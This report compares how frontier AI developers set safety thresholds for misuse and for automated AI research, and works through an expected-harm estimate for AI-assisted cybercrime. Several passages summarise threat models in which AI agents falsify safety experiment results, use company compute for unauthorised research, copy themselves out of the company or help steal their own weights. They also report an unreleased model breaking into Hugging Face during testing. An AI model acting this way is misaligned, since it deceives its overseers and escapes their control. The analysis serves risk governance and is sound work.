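# Setting safety thresholds for AI misuse and for automated AI research

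## What is a risk threshold, and which two risks are at issue?

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies that state which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards, such as tighter security around a model's files or filters on its output. A threshold is the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Thresholds are difficult to set, partly because most of the harms in question have never happened at the scale that worries people. Developers take quite different approaches to two risks. The first is misuse, in which a person uses a model to attack others. For this risk, developers can try to calculate how much extra harm to expect. The second is automated AI research, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. Because this risk involves no single attack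 whose harm they could calculate, developers watch for a jump in the speed of AI progress.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the first one in September of that year. Twelve companies had a framework by 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

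At an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The commitment let each company define its thresholds by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, and companies made use of that freedom. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a preprint from July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues complain that developers wrote their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, so outsiders struggle to compare them or to check whether a model has crossed one.

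### Risk, capability and compute

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three units in which a threshold can be set. They differ in how close they come to measuring harm, which is what people care about.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone is willing to accept. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest limits such as a maximum increase of Y percentage points in the chance that cybercriminals use a system to do X amount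 of economic damage.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework requires more safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic can apply this threshold without estimating how many such people would try to do so.

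A compute threshold is set on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties. The main advantage of training compute as a measure is that a developer can forecast it early. But it is a poor guide to how much the finished model could help a terrorist, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

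In principle, a risk threshold is the right kind to use, because a developer that aims to keep expected deaths below some number should estimate expected deaths. Most developers nevertheless rely on capability thresholds, which Anterola and colleagues, citing METR's survey, report in nine of the twelve published policies. The main reason is that a company can test its model's capabilities directly, but to estimate risk it must also know how many people would attempt an attack, how skilled they are and what defences they would meet. For the attacks that matter most, there are hardly any past cases on which to base those estimates. Koessler and colleagues add that AI is a general-purpose technology with harmless and harmful uses, that a company facing a numerical limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and that someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits and against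 the cost of safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds indirectly. The first step is to decide how much risk is acceptable. The second is to build a risk model, which maps the pathways from the AI system to the harm, and use it to find the model ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and the company then tests for it instead of estimating the risk afresh at every release. US nuclear regulators similarly derive required safety measures from risk limits. The indirect route depends on the same shaky estimates as the direct one, so Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds without determining them. Still, a company that estimates the risk in advance does so without the pressure of a finished model and a launch date, and outsiders can challenge the estimate. If a developer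 skips this exercise, its capability threshold may still be sensible, but nobody can tell how much risk the company has accepted by choosing it.

### Misuse and automated AI research

Misuse risk is the risk that an AI system helps a human actor cause harm. For example, a criminal gang might use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's network and help write ransomware, then lock the hospital's records. This is misuse whether the gang pays for the model or steals it, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers both deployed and stolen models.

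Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. For example, AI agents in a laboratory might propose changes to the next model, write the training code, run the experiments and choose which changes to keep, while the human staff read the summaries. Even without an attack, developers worry about the pace of progress that might follow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than the company's oversight can identify and mitigate them, including risks to human control of the AI system itself. Google DeepMind likewise treats this research ability as one that could weaken society's capacity to manage AI risks in general, including misuse.

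Discussions of these thresholds also use the terms baseline, uplift and expected harm. The baseline is the harm, or the rate of progress, that would occur without the AI contribution being assessed. Uplift is how much AI raises an actor's chance of success above the baseline. In an invented example, if 2 in 100 groups would succeed at an attack with textbooks and a search engine, and 5 in 100 would succeed with a model's help, the uplift is three percentage points. Expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, usually for one year. The amount above the baseline is the harm attributed to AI.

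How much uplift a model shows depends on the baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel chemical and biological weapons, gives as its example a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model will generally show less uplift against the 2023 models than against the 2021 tools, and less still against a competitor's chatbot from last month. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may take into account that other public models are just as capable and less well guarded. This reasoning is sound for any one release, but if every developer uses it, each can truthfully report that its own model adds little while the total risk keeps rising. Anthropic has committed to say so when it considers the absolute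 risk from a model significant, even if its own marginal contribution may be small.

A release condition is how a developer makes a model available. From broadest to narrowest, the conditions are open weights, which anyone can download, alter and strip of safeguards; public access through an app or programming interface; access for vetted users; and use inside the company only. For misuse, a narrower release generally means less harm. Anterola and colleagues measure this with an exposure scalar, which is the harm under a given release condition divided by the harm under public access. Public access therefore has a value of 1, gated access falls below 1, and open weights can exceed it. Automated research does not follow this pattern, because AI systems would speed up AI development inside the developer's own company. Google DeepMind therefore requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before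 high-risk internal use of a model that reaches its research thresholds. For its misuse thresholds, this requirement applies only to external release.

### How severe the harm must be

Safety frameworks address extreme harm, but developers and legislators define it differently. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Two American state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set much lower thresholds. According to Anterola and colleagues' summary, the laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage.

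| | People killed or gravely injured | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 | More than 1 billion dollars |

A cyberattack that cost 20 billion dollars and injured nobody would be large enough for the Californian definition but would fall well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI says it set the bar high to give the worst risks proportionate attention, and that its other safety work addresses many lesser harms. Anthropic puts no general figure on catastrophic risk. It has in mind dangers such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it handles the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also responds separately to the Californian law and to the European Union's code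 of practice for general-purpose AI, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of OpenAI's own thresholds.

These definitions specify which disasters count, but none gives a number for how probable a disaster may become before a developer has to act, so none is yet a risk threshold of the kind that aviation has. SB 53 also counts the property damage from a single incident, as Anterola and colleagues point out, whereas a calculation of expected harm normally gives a yearly total over many incidents. An expected harm of one billion dollars a year might come from a thousand modest frauds, none of which would come near the legal definition.

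### Which developers cover which risks

OpenAI sets thresholds for a type of capability only if it passes five tests. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible causal path to severe harm, and the harm must be large enough in scale. The harm must also be something people could not cause with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three types of capability pass: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. High means a significant increase in existing dangers, and Critical means an unprecedented kind of danger.

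Google DeepMind and Anthropic have similar but not identical lists of risks. In the table, "yes" means that the company's current framework has at least one threshold for the risk.

| Developer and current version | Cyber | Biological | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Yes | Yes, with chemical | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No | Yes, with chemical | Yes |
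| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes | Yes, with chemical, radiological and nuclear | Yes |

Anthropic is the only one of the three companies without a cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, described the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks but put off deciding where to set the threshold. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the subject, and the four revisions since then have not restored it. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic still evaluates its models for cyber ability, but its policy does not require any safeguards based on the results. Anthropic may still take precautions against cyber misuse, but a comparison of cyber thresholds can cover only the other two companies.

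The frameworks change so often that any comparison becomes dated within months. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in version 3.0 of both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies. Both companies have since revised their policies without changing which of the three risks they cover. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. In version 3.4, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research, which it acknowledges "has proven difficult to operationalize".

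OpenAI's version is the oldest of the three now in force and the least settled. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI made this decision because it had concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber, and because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The old thresholds stayed in use, and in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI applied them to designate Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new requirements that the company had introduced by mid-November, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its intended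 use. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new edition of the framework by then, so version 2 is still the text to rely on.

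## Why are misuse and automated AI research measured by different methods?

Anterola and colleagues, who use both methods, need only a few sentences to explain why they drop expected harm when they turn from misuse to automated AI research. Combined with some points that Google DeepMind makes about internal use, their reasons amount to the following argument:

1. A developer can calculate expected harm only if it can describe a path to that harm, with an attacker, a target, a series of steps and a result that someone can count.
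2. Misuse has such a path.
3. Automated AI research has no single path to harm. It makes many other risks worse.
4. Automated AI research has no precedent, so past cases cannot supply the estimates that a calculation needs.
5. Misuse depends on who can get access to a model. AI systems automate research inside the developer's own company, where limits on release have no effect.
6. A developer can observe the speed of AI progress directly.
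7. Therefore, developers should calculate expected harm for misuse and watch the speed of progress for automated AI research.

The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends mostly on the claims about paths to harm. The lack of precedent adds little support, and the point about release is a better reason to use different safeguards for the two risks than to measure them differently.

### Paths to harm

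Analysts of misuse start from an attack scenario. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts at Google DeepMind write realistic accounts of who might attack, what the attacker would do with the model and how much damage to expect. In one scenario that Anterola and colleagues use, a criminal group breaks into a small or medium-sized business through a flaw in an application and demands a ransom. An analyst can ask how many such groups there are, how often they get through each stage of the attack, what a successful attack costs the victim and which stages a model would make easier.

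Misuse usually has a definable path to harm, but some kinds don't fit this pattern well. For example, Google DeepMind has a misuse threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It is hard to define the stages of such an attack or a unit for measuring the damage, and Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory.

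Automated AI research could cause harm in several ways. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes those that emerged from a two-day workshop with 20 participants. AI agents with goals that their developers did not intend might falsify the results of safety experiments, or use the company's computers for unauthorised research. Thieves might steal a model and use it to build stronger ones without hiring a team of researchers. A model might copy itself out of the company and continue to improve. AI abilities might also advance faster than governments and safety teams can respond, which Clymer and colleagues call adaptation lag.

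Most of these paths stop before they reach a harm that anyone can count, and adaptation lag need not even involve an attacker. Suppose research speeds up, a new AI model turns out to be good at designing weapons, and the government learns of this too late to prepare. If people then die in an attack, a model of misuse risk would already include their deaths. To find the harm due to faster research, an analyst would have to know how much the speed-up raised the probability of this attack, of every other kind of attack, and of humans losing control of AI systems. Estimating the harm from automated research would therefore require estimates for all the other risks, and some of those estimates do not exist yet.

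Theft comes closest to an ordinary attack chain, since an analyst could add two stages at the start in which the attacker steals the model and then improves it. Clymer and colleagues set one threshold for AI agents that could improve enough, within about a year and with little human help, to be able to cause tens of millions of deaths. But they call their accounts of how this improvement might happen speculative, and they are highly uncertain whether it would happen. They give the size of a possible catastrophe but not the probabilities needed to calculate expected harm.

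Shah and colleagues also treat faster progress as something that affects other risks, listing it among their background assumptions instead of as a separate risk area. They find it plausible that automated research will produce more and better AI systems, which will then automate more research, and that this loop would leave people very little time to notice problems and react. This supports the claim that automated research causes harm largely by making other risks worse.

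### The lack of precedent

A lack of precedent can't be the deciding reason for measuring automated AI research differently from misuse, because it is also a problem for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues say that it is not currently feasible to model the harm from automated AI research because it is "historically unprecedented". But they also acknowledge that the number of successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is effectively zero, so nobody can check an estimate against real cases. They still keep the expected-harm model for biology and conclude that it needs better estimates from experts.

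Analysts can divide a biological attack into stages and ask a specialist how likely a novice would be to complete each one, assuming the novice had completed the earlier ones. The specialist may be wrong, but the question is clear, and two specialists who disagree can identify the stage they disagree about. A question this specific is much harder to ask about automated research, because the answer would depend on which abilities the faster research produced, who obtained them and how quickly everyone else adapted.

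| Risk | Describable path to harm | Usable record of past cases | What the expected-harm method gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Yes | Yes | A rough number |
| Biological misuse | Yes | No | A model, but no number yet |
| Automated AI research | No single path | No | Neither |

Developers may get data on automated research sooner than on biological attacks. A company that hands more of its research to AI systems can record how much faster it works, while everyone hopes that large biological attacks will never happen. But even with excellent records of research speed, an analyst would not know how a given speed-up leads to deaths or economic damage. Analysts can calculate the harm only if they can define a path to it, and how far they should trust the result depends on the data.

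### Where the risk arises

Restricting a model's release reduces misuse risk but does not slow research inside the company. Anterola and colleagues estimate that, as of June 2026, internal use was the only release condition that clearly kept the cyber risk from the most advanced models within the range they consider acceptable. Governments may know little about this internal use. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the American and British government institutes tested models only before external release and had no way to track systems companies used internally.

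The two risks differ, but less sharply than the argument for two methods implies. Limits on release also reduce part of the risk from automated AI research, because an outsider with access to a strong enough model could use it to develop dangerous AI. Misuse can also happen inside a company, for example if an employee uses a model to commit crimes. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against this at its current misuse thresholds.

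It also does not show that the risks need different measurements. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from cyberattacks for models that stay inside the company. They could do the same for automated research if it had a clear path to harm.

Google DeepMind measures misuse and automated AI research differently because of how much effort outsiders might put into each. Outsiders may try much harder than the company's own testers to get dangerous help from a model, so misuse tests can make the model look safer than it is. Google DeepMind does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into using its models for AI research than it does itself. It can therefore look at how much the models have sped up its own work, as well as their test results.

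A developer can also wait for evidence of faster progress, which it cannot do with misuse. Shah and colleagues point out that nobody can wait for severe harm to happen before deciding how to prevent it. For misuse, the most direct evidence would be successful attacks, which would harm people. Faster research does not injure anyone by itself, so a developer can use it as a signal, provided there is still enough time to respond.

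### Is automated research a form of misuse?

Anterola and colleagues state that automated AI research is not a misuse risk. Google DeepMind used to treat it as one. The February 2025 version of its framework, which Clymer and colleagues quote, described the danger as "the misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". The company said this could lead to powerful AI models being developed unsafely or spreading to more people. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a short summary of that version, likewise mentions only misuse and deceptive alignment, in which an AI system hides its real goals.

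Google DeepMind has since changed its position, and in version 3.0, from September 2025, it gave automated research a category separate from misuse. It named three concerns about models that can speed up AI progress: they may be better able to undermine human control, companies may have an incentive to use them more widely and take greater risks, and outsiders may misuse them to build other powerful models. Google DeepMind (2025) explained in its announcement that these abilities bring misalignment risks as well as misuse risks. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it put automated research and misalignment in the same section and called research ability a "cross-cutting risk factor". Google DeepMind now largely agrees with Anterola and colleagues, although it still counts misuse as one way automated research could lead to harm.

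The way Shah and colleagues group risks helps to explain why the older classification was too narrow. They sort risks mainly by who intends harm, because a malicious person and a malicious AI system call for different safeguards. Their four groups are misuse, in which the user intends harm; misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend; mistakes, in which the AI system does not realise that it is causing harm; and structural risks, which come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems. They warn that the groups overlap, for example when a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

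The risks from automated research can fall into any of these groups, only one of which is misuse. A thief who uses a stolen model to build a more dangerous one is misusing it. An agent that secretly falsifies a safety test is misaligned. An agent might also introduce a serious bug by mistake, and competition might push several companies to automate faster than any of them thinks wise.

Whether a developer classifies automated research as misuse matters most for oversight inside the company. A developer that sees it purely as misuse will focus on keeping the model away from dangerous people. It could withhold the model, guard it closely and consider the problem solved, while its own AI agents wrote the training code for the next model. To prevent this, Clymer and colleagues recommend that staff thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models, even when AI agents do most of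 the work. They also recommend that the company be able to detect agents that use large amounts of computing power for unauthorised purposes. Unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy, both safeguards have to work even if the agents try to get around them.

Protection against theft matters under either classification. In February 2025, while Google DeepMind (2025) still described the risk as misuse, it recommended particularly high security for models with strong research abilities. It continues to recommend stricter security for these models than for those that reach its misuse thresholds. Its current security levels broadly follow a scale that the research organisation RAND developed for protecting model weights, on which a higher number means stricter security.

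| Google DeepMind threshold, version 3.1 | Security level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | 2+ | Theft could be very damaging, but the people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be capable of stealing it |
| Cyber misuse | 2+ | Defenders can use AI too, and society can adapt |
| Research: AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 | A thief could use the model to develop more powerful ones |
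| Research: AI can do the work of any of the company's AI research teams at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach much more powerful abilities |

Google DeepMind recommends level 3 security for AI research acceleration, rather than a stricter level, because it expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's working systems. A thief who took only the weights would not get all of that benefit. The company also says that protection against theft generally helps with both misuse and research risks, but that safeguards on how people use a model must differ between the two. A developer that stops classifying automated research as misuse therefore needs to add internal oversight but has no reason to relax its security.

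### The price of each method

The expected-harm method gives a number in deaths or dollars, which a developer can compare with a limit or use to choose between ways of releasing a model. But the number comes from multiplying several estimates, so their errors can multiply too. If an analyst's estimates of the number of attacks, their chance of success and the harm per success could each be three times too high or too low, the result could be 27 times too high or too low. Koessler and colleagues advise against relying on risk thresholds alone because risk estimates are unreliable. The method also leaves out any type of attack the analyst did not think of.

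The speed of AI progress is easier to observe, and outsiders can check it if they have test scores and release dates for a company's models. But it does not measure how much harm to expect. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold at five times the past rate of progress, a figure they took from thresholds companies had already published, without estimating the harm at that speed. A company that closely supervises its AI agents and one that barely supervises them could both reach this threshold.

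A measure of speed can also miss major dangers that come from automation itself, such as the loss of human oversight. Clymer and colleagues distinguish these from the risks of rapid improvement. A company could hand most of its research to AI agents to save money while its models improved at the usual pace. Its staff might gradually stop understanding how the agents built and tested those models, and a threshold based on speed would not be crossed.

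## How is the expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks calculated?

Cybercrime is the easiest misuse risk to quantify because it happens constantly and surveys and crime reports capture some of its cost. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. Most of the inputs are their own guesses, but the estimate still supports the modest conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year if defenders gained nothing from AI. It does not show how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

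### Cyber thresholds at the three companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their cyber thresholds quite differently. OpenAI's refers to zero-day exploits, which attack software through flaws its makers do not yet know about.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice |
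| OpenAI, Critical | Find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | No threshold |

The Google DeepMind wording comes from version 3.0 of its framework, and version 3.1 still has a cyber threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, notes that Anthropic sorts AI-assisted cyber offences into risk tiers in a compliance framework separate from its main policy. Anthropic does not explicitly present these tiers as thresholds.

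Testers can check whether a model has reached either of OpenAI's two levels without estimating damage, because the levels describe abilities. Google DeepMind has to estimate harm to apply its threshold, which describes a result. The same model could reach OpenAI's High level and stay below Google DeepMind's threshold, for example if it automated attacks that criminals already carry out cheaply without it. Anterola and colleagues want to convert these two thresholds into expected harm per year so that outsiders can compare them, which they consider feasible because the two describe roughly the same danger. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies.

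Other developers word their thresholds differently. Magic, one of the companies that Jackson and colleagues compare, includes a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days by at least a factor of ten. A tester could try to measure that reduction, but nobody knows how many more attacks it would cause. Meta starts from outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams, and works back to the abilities a model would need to cause them. Jackson and colleagues complain that many company thresholds rely on benchmark scores or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks.

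### The six steps

Anterola and colleagues take their procedure from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It has six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The standard categories for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, so analysts keep a small set that past cases and common sense support, plus a few that AI might make possible for the first time.
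2. **Break each scenario into quantities.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of completing each stage of the attack, and the damage from a success.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** Analysts use incident records and case studies to estimate every quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. **Choose key risk indicators.** A key risk indicator is a measurable test result that stands in for a quantity in the risk model. It is usually a score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for AI models.
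5. **Estimate the uplift.** Analysts pick about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they ask experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed if this were the hardest task the attacker's AI model could reliably solve.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range that an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible totals.

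Analysts must judge how finely to divide an attack. Small stages are easier than a whole attack for experts to estimate and for analysts to match to benchmarks. But an analyst who divides the attack may overlook some ways an attacker could succeed, while an expert who judges the attack as a whole may allow for them without listing them.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether expert review catches errors in the baseline. They altered three of twelve probabilities before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to the three altered ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one specialist, and it is easier to notice a wrong probability than to supply the right one.

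Benchmarks become outdated quickly. To be a good indicator, a benchmark must be relevant to the risk, accepted by other researchers and hard enough that the best models still fail many of its tasks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the six steps to nine kinds of cyberattack using a benchmark called Cybench, on which a leading model then solved 55 per cent of the tasks. By July 2026 the best score was about 93 per cent, and Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as too easy. Keeping such an estimate current requires finding a harder benchmark and asking the experts again.

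### The formula

An attack pathway is one type of attack by one type of actor. Its expected harm for a year is:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average damage from a success. The harm that AI adds is the sum, over all pathways, of the difference between the two cases:

added harm = sum of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

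AI can raise any of the three quantities, and the increases multiply. If AI led to 10 per cent more attempts and raised the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.60, expected harm would rise by 32 per cent, because 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32.

The result applies to a model with public access. For any other release condition, the analyst multiplies it by the exposure scalar.

To find P, an analyst can use an attack chain, the sequence of stages an attack must complete to succeed. The chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances of completing each stage, where each chance is calculated only for attackers who have completed the earlier stages. Suppose that half of all groups are skilled and complete each of two stages 90 per cent of the time, while the unskilled half complete each stage 10 per cent of the time. On average, 50 per cent of groups complete the first stage. Most of these are skilled,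 so 82 per cent of them also complete the second, and the chance of completing both is 0.50 × 0.82, or 41 per cent. Multiplying the 50 per cent averages for the two stages would give 25 per cent, which is too low.

Some stages of an attack can succeed in more than one way. For example, an attacker may get into a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and needs only one of these to work. If their chances of success are 0.3 and 0.2 and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 0.44.

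### The baseline

The baseline comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. They reviewed 27 estimates of what cybercrime costs the world, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Security companies had produced some of the highest, and they have a commercial reason to make the problem look large. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore built their own estimate from surveys of victims and figures for security spending:

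| Part of the baseline | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Direct losses of individuals | About 200 billion |
| Losses and clean-up costs of businesses | About 200 billion |
| Spending on prevention | About 100 billion |
| Total | About 500 billion |

Anterola and colleagues' 90 per cent confidence interval for the worldwide cost of cyberattacks runs from 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars. They scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world, and left out costs that are hard to measure, such as stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. As a lower bound, they use the FBI's count for 2024, which was 16.6 billion dollars from about 860,000 complaints.

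One billion dollars is a very low limit compared with a baseline this large. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that AI would have to increase cybercrime by only about 0.2 per cent to add a billion dollars of harm a year, and by about 20 per cent to add 100 billion. They also warn that the data are too poor for anyone to observe such increases directly. A developer could therefore exceed a one-billion-dollar limit without anyone being able to confirm it from crime figures, so judging whether it has done so depends entirely on the risk model.

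The baseline also fits the formula imperfectly because it includes spending on prevention. Anterola and colleagues distribute the whole 500 billion dollars over successful attacks, but companies spend about a fifth of it on prevention whether or not anyone attacks them. Without that fifth, the estimate of the added harm would fall from about 68 billion to about 54 billion dollars. Some prevention spending belongs in the total, since more attacks would probably lead companies to spend more on it, but this spending would not rise in proportion to the number of successful attacks.

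### The worked example

Anterola and colleagues divide cybercrime into ten pathways. For each, they guess how many extra attempts a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause and how often those attempts would succeed. They assume the damage from each successful attempt stays the same.

| Pathway | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Damage per success (dollars) | Added harm (billion dollars) |
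|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password phishing, account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 0.12 | 10,000 | 19.2 |
| Simple malware | 20 million | 15% | 0.12 | 20,000 | 7.2 |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 0.20 | 250,000 | 15.0 |
| Ransomware, smaller businesses | 500,000 | 10% | 0.30 | 550,000 | 8.25 |
| Ransomware, large enterprises | 50,000 | 10% | 0.60 | 4 million | 12.0 |
| Data theft and extortion, large enterprises | 25,000 | 10% | 0.60 | 4 million | 6.0 |
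| Four pathways for the most capable attackers | About 3,300 | 2–5% | 0.001–0.01 | 50 million to 10 billion | 0.25 |
| Total | | | | | 67.9 |

For ransomware against large enterprises, a 10 per cent increase in attempts means 5,000 extra attacks a year. At a success rate of 0.60, 3,000 of them succeed. Each successful attack costs 4 million dollars, so the extra attacks cost 12 billion dollars a year.

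This figure leaves out any benefit to existing attackers. Without AI, the pathway has 50,000 attempts a year, a success rate of 0.50 and a yearly cost of 100 billion dollars. If the success rate rose to 0.60 for all attackers, 55,000 attempts would cost 132 billion dollars, and the added harm would be 32 billion dollars instead of 12 billion. Making the same change to the first six rows of the table would raise the total from 67.9 billion to about 164 billion dollars.

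Anterola and colleagues explain that their success rate applies only to the additional attempts that AI makes possible. This definition is consistent, but it assumes that existing ransomware gangs gain nothing from the model, and they seem at least as likely as newcomers to use it. However, the 0.60 may be the wrong number for existing gangs, because it comes from a test in which an AI agent attacked a simulated network, while the 0.50 is a guess about human criminals attacking real companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a success rate of only 0.20 in the same test. Applied to existing gangs, that figure would imply that access to GPT-5.5 makes their attacks less successful, but a gang would ignore a tool that made it worse. Estimating what existing attackers gain would require measuring how well people do with the model's help.

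The other inputs are no firmer. Anterola and colleagues chose the baseline figures for the ten pathways so that they would add up to 500 billion dollars. They could have assigned more of the harm to ransomware and less to phishing, and the total would have looked just as plausible. They also skip the sixth step of the procedure, so they give 67.9 billion dollars without a range. They say that the numbers are illustrative and that nobody should use them to decide on a release.

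### From public access to other release conditions

Anterola and colleagues calculate the exposure scalar by multiplying the share of attackers who can get access, the share of the model's ability that remains usable, the volume of use the developer allows, and the chance that misuse goes undetected. They then add a term for leaks, such as theft of the model.

| Release condition | Exposure scalar | Added harm a year |
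|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 135.8 billion dollars |
| Public access | 1 | 67.9 billion dollars |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | 39.3 billion dollars |
| Vetted users only | 0.001–0.09 | 0.32 billion dollars |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Less than 0.01 billion dollars |

Two rows give a range because the scalar depends on the attacker. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting excludes nearly all amateur criminals but few spies working for a state, who can pose as legitimate customers.

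To keep the added harm below one billion dollars a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5 per cent, of its level under public access. The limit would be about 7 per cent if the true baseline were 100 billion dollars, and about 0.7 per cent if it were a trillion. In the table, safety filters alone leave exposure far above 1.5 per cent. Vetted access reduces it to about 0.5 per cent, but the scalars behind that figure are guesses too. If vetting and monitoring let through a little over three times as much misuse as Anterola and colleagues assume, vetted access would also exceed the 1.5 per cent limit. They treat this limit as a target that auditors could check, for example by testing how often a false identity passes the vetting, and they do not claim that any company meets it.

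The value for internal use is near zero because the formula counts only harm from people who misuse or steal the model. It omits cases where a model attacks outsiders without anyone asking it to, as an unreleased OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face.

### The 32-step range

The success rate of 0.60 comes from a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses one that imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps from entry to full control. Because an AI agent has to complete the steps in sequence, the test comes closer to a real intrusion than a benchmark made up of separate puzzles. Anterola and colleagues collected these results:

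| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Runs that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
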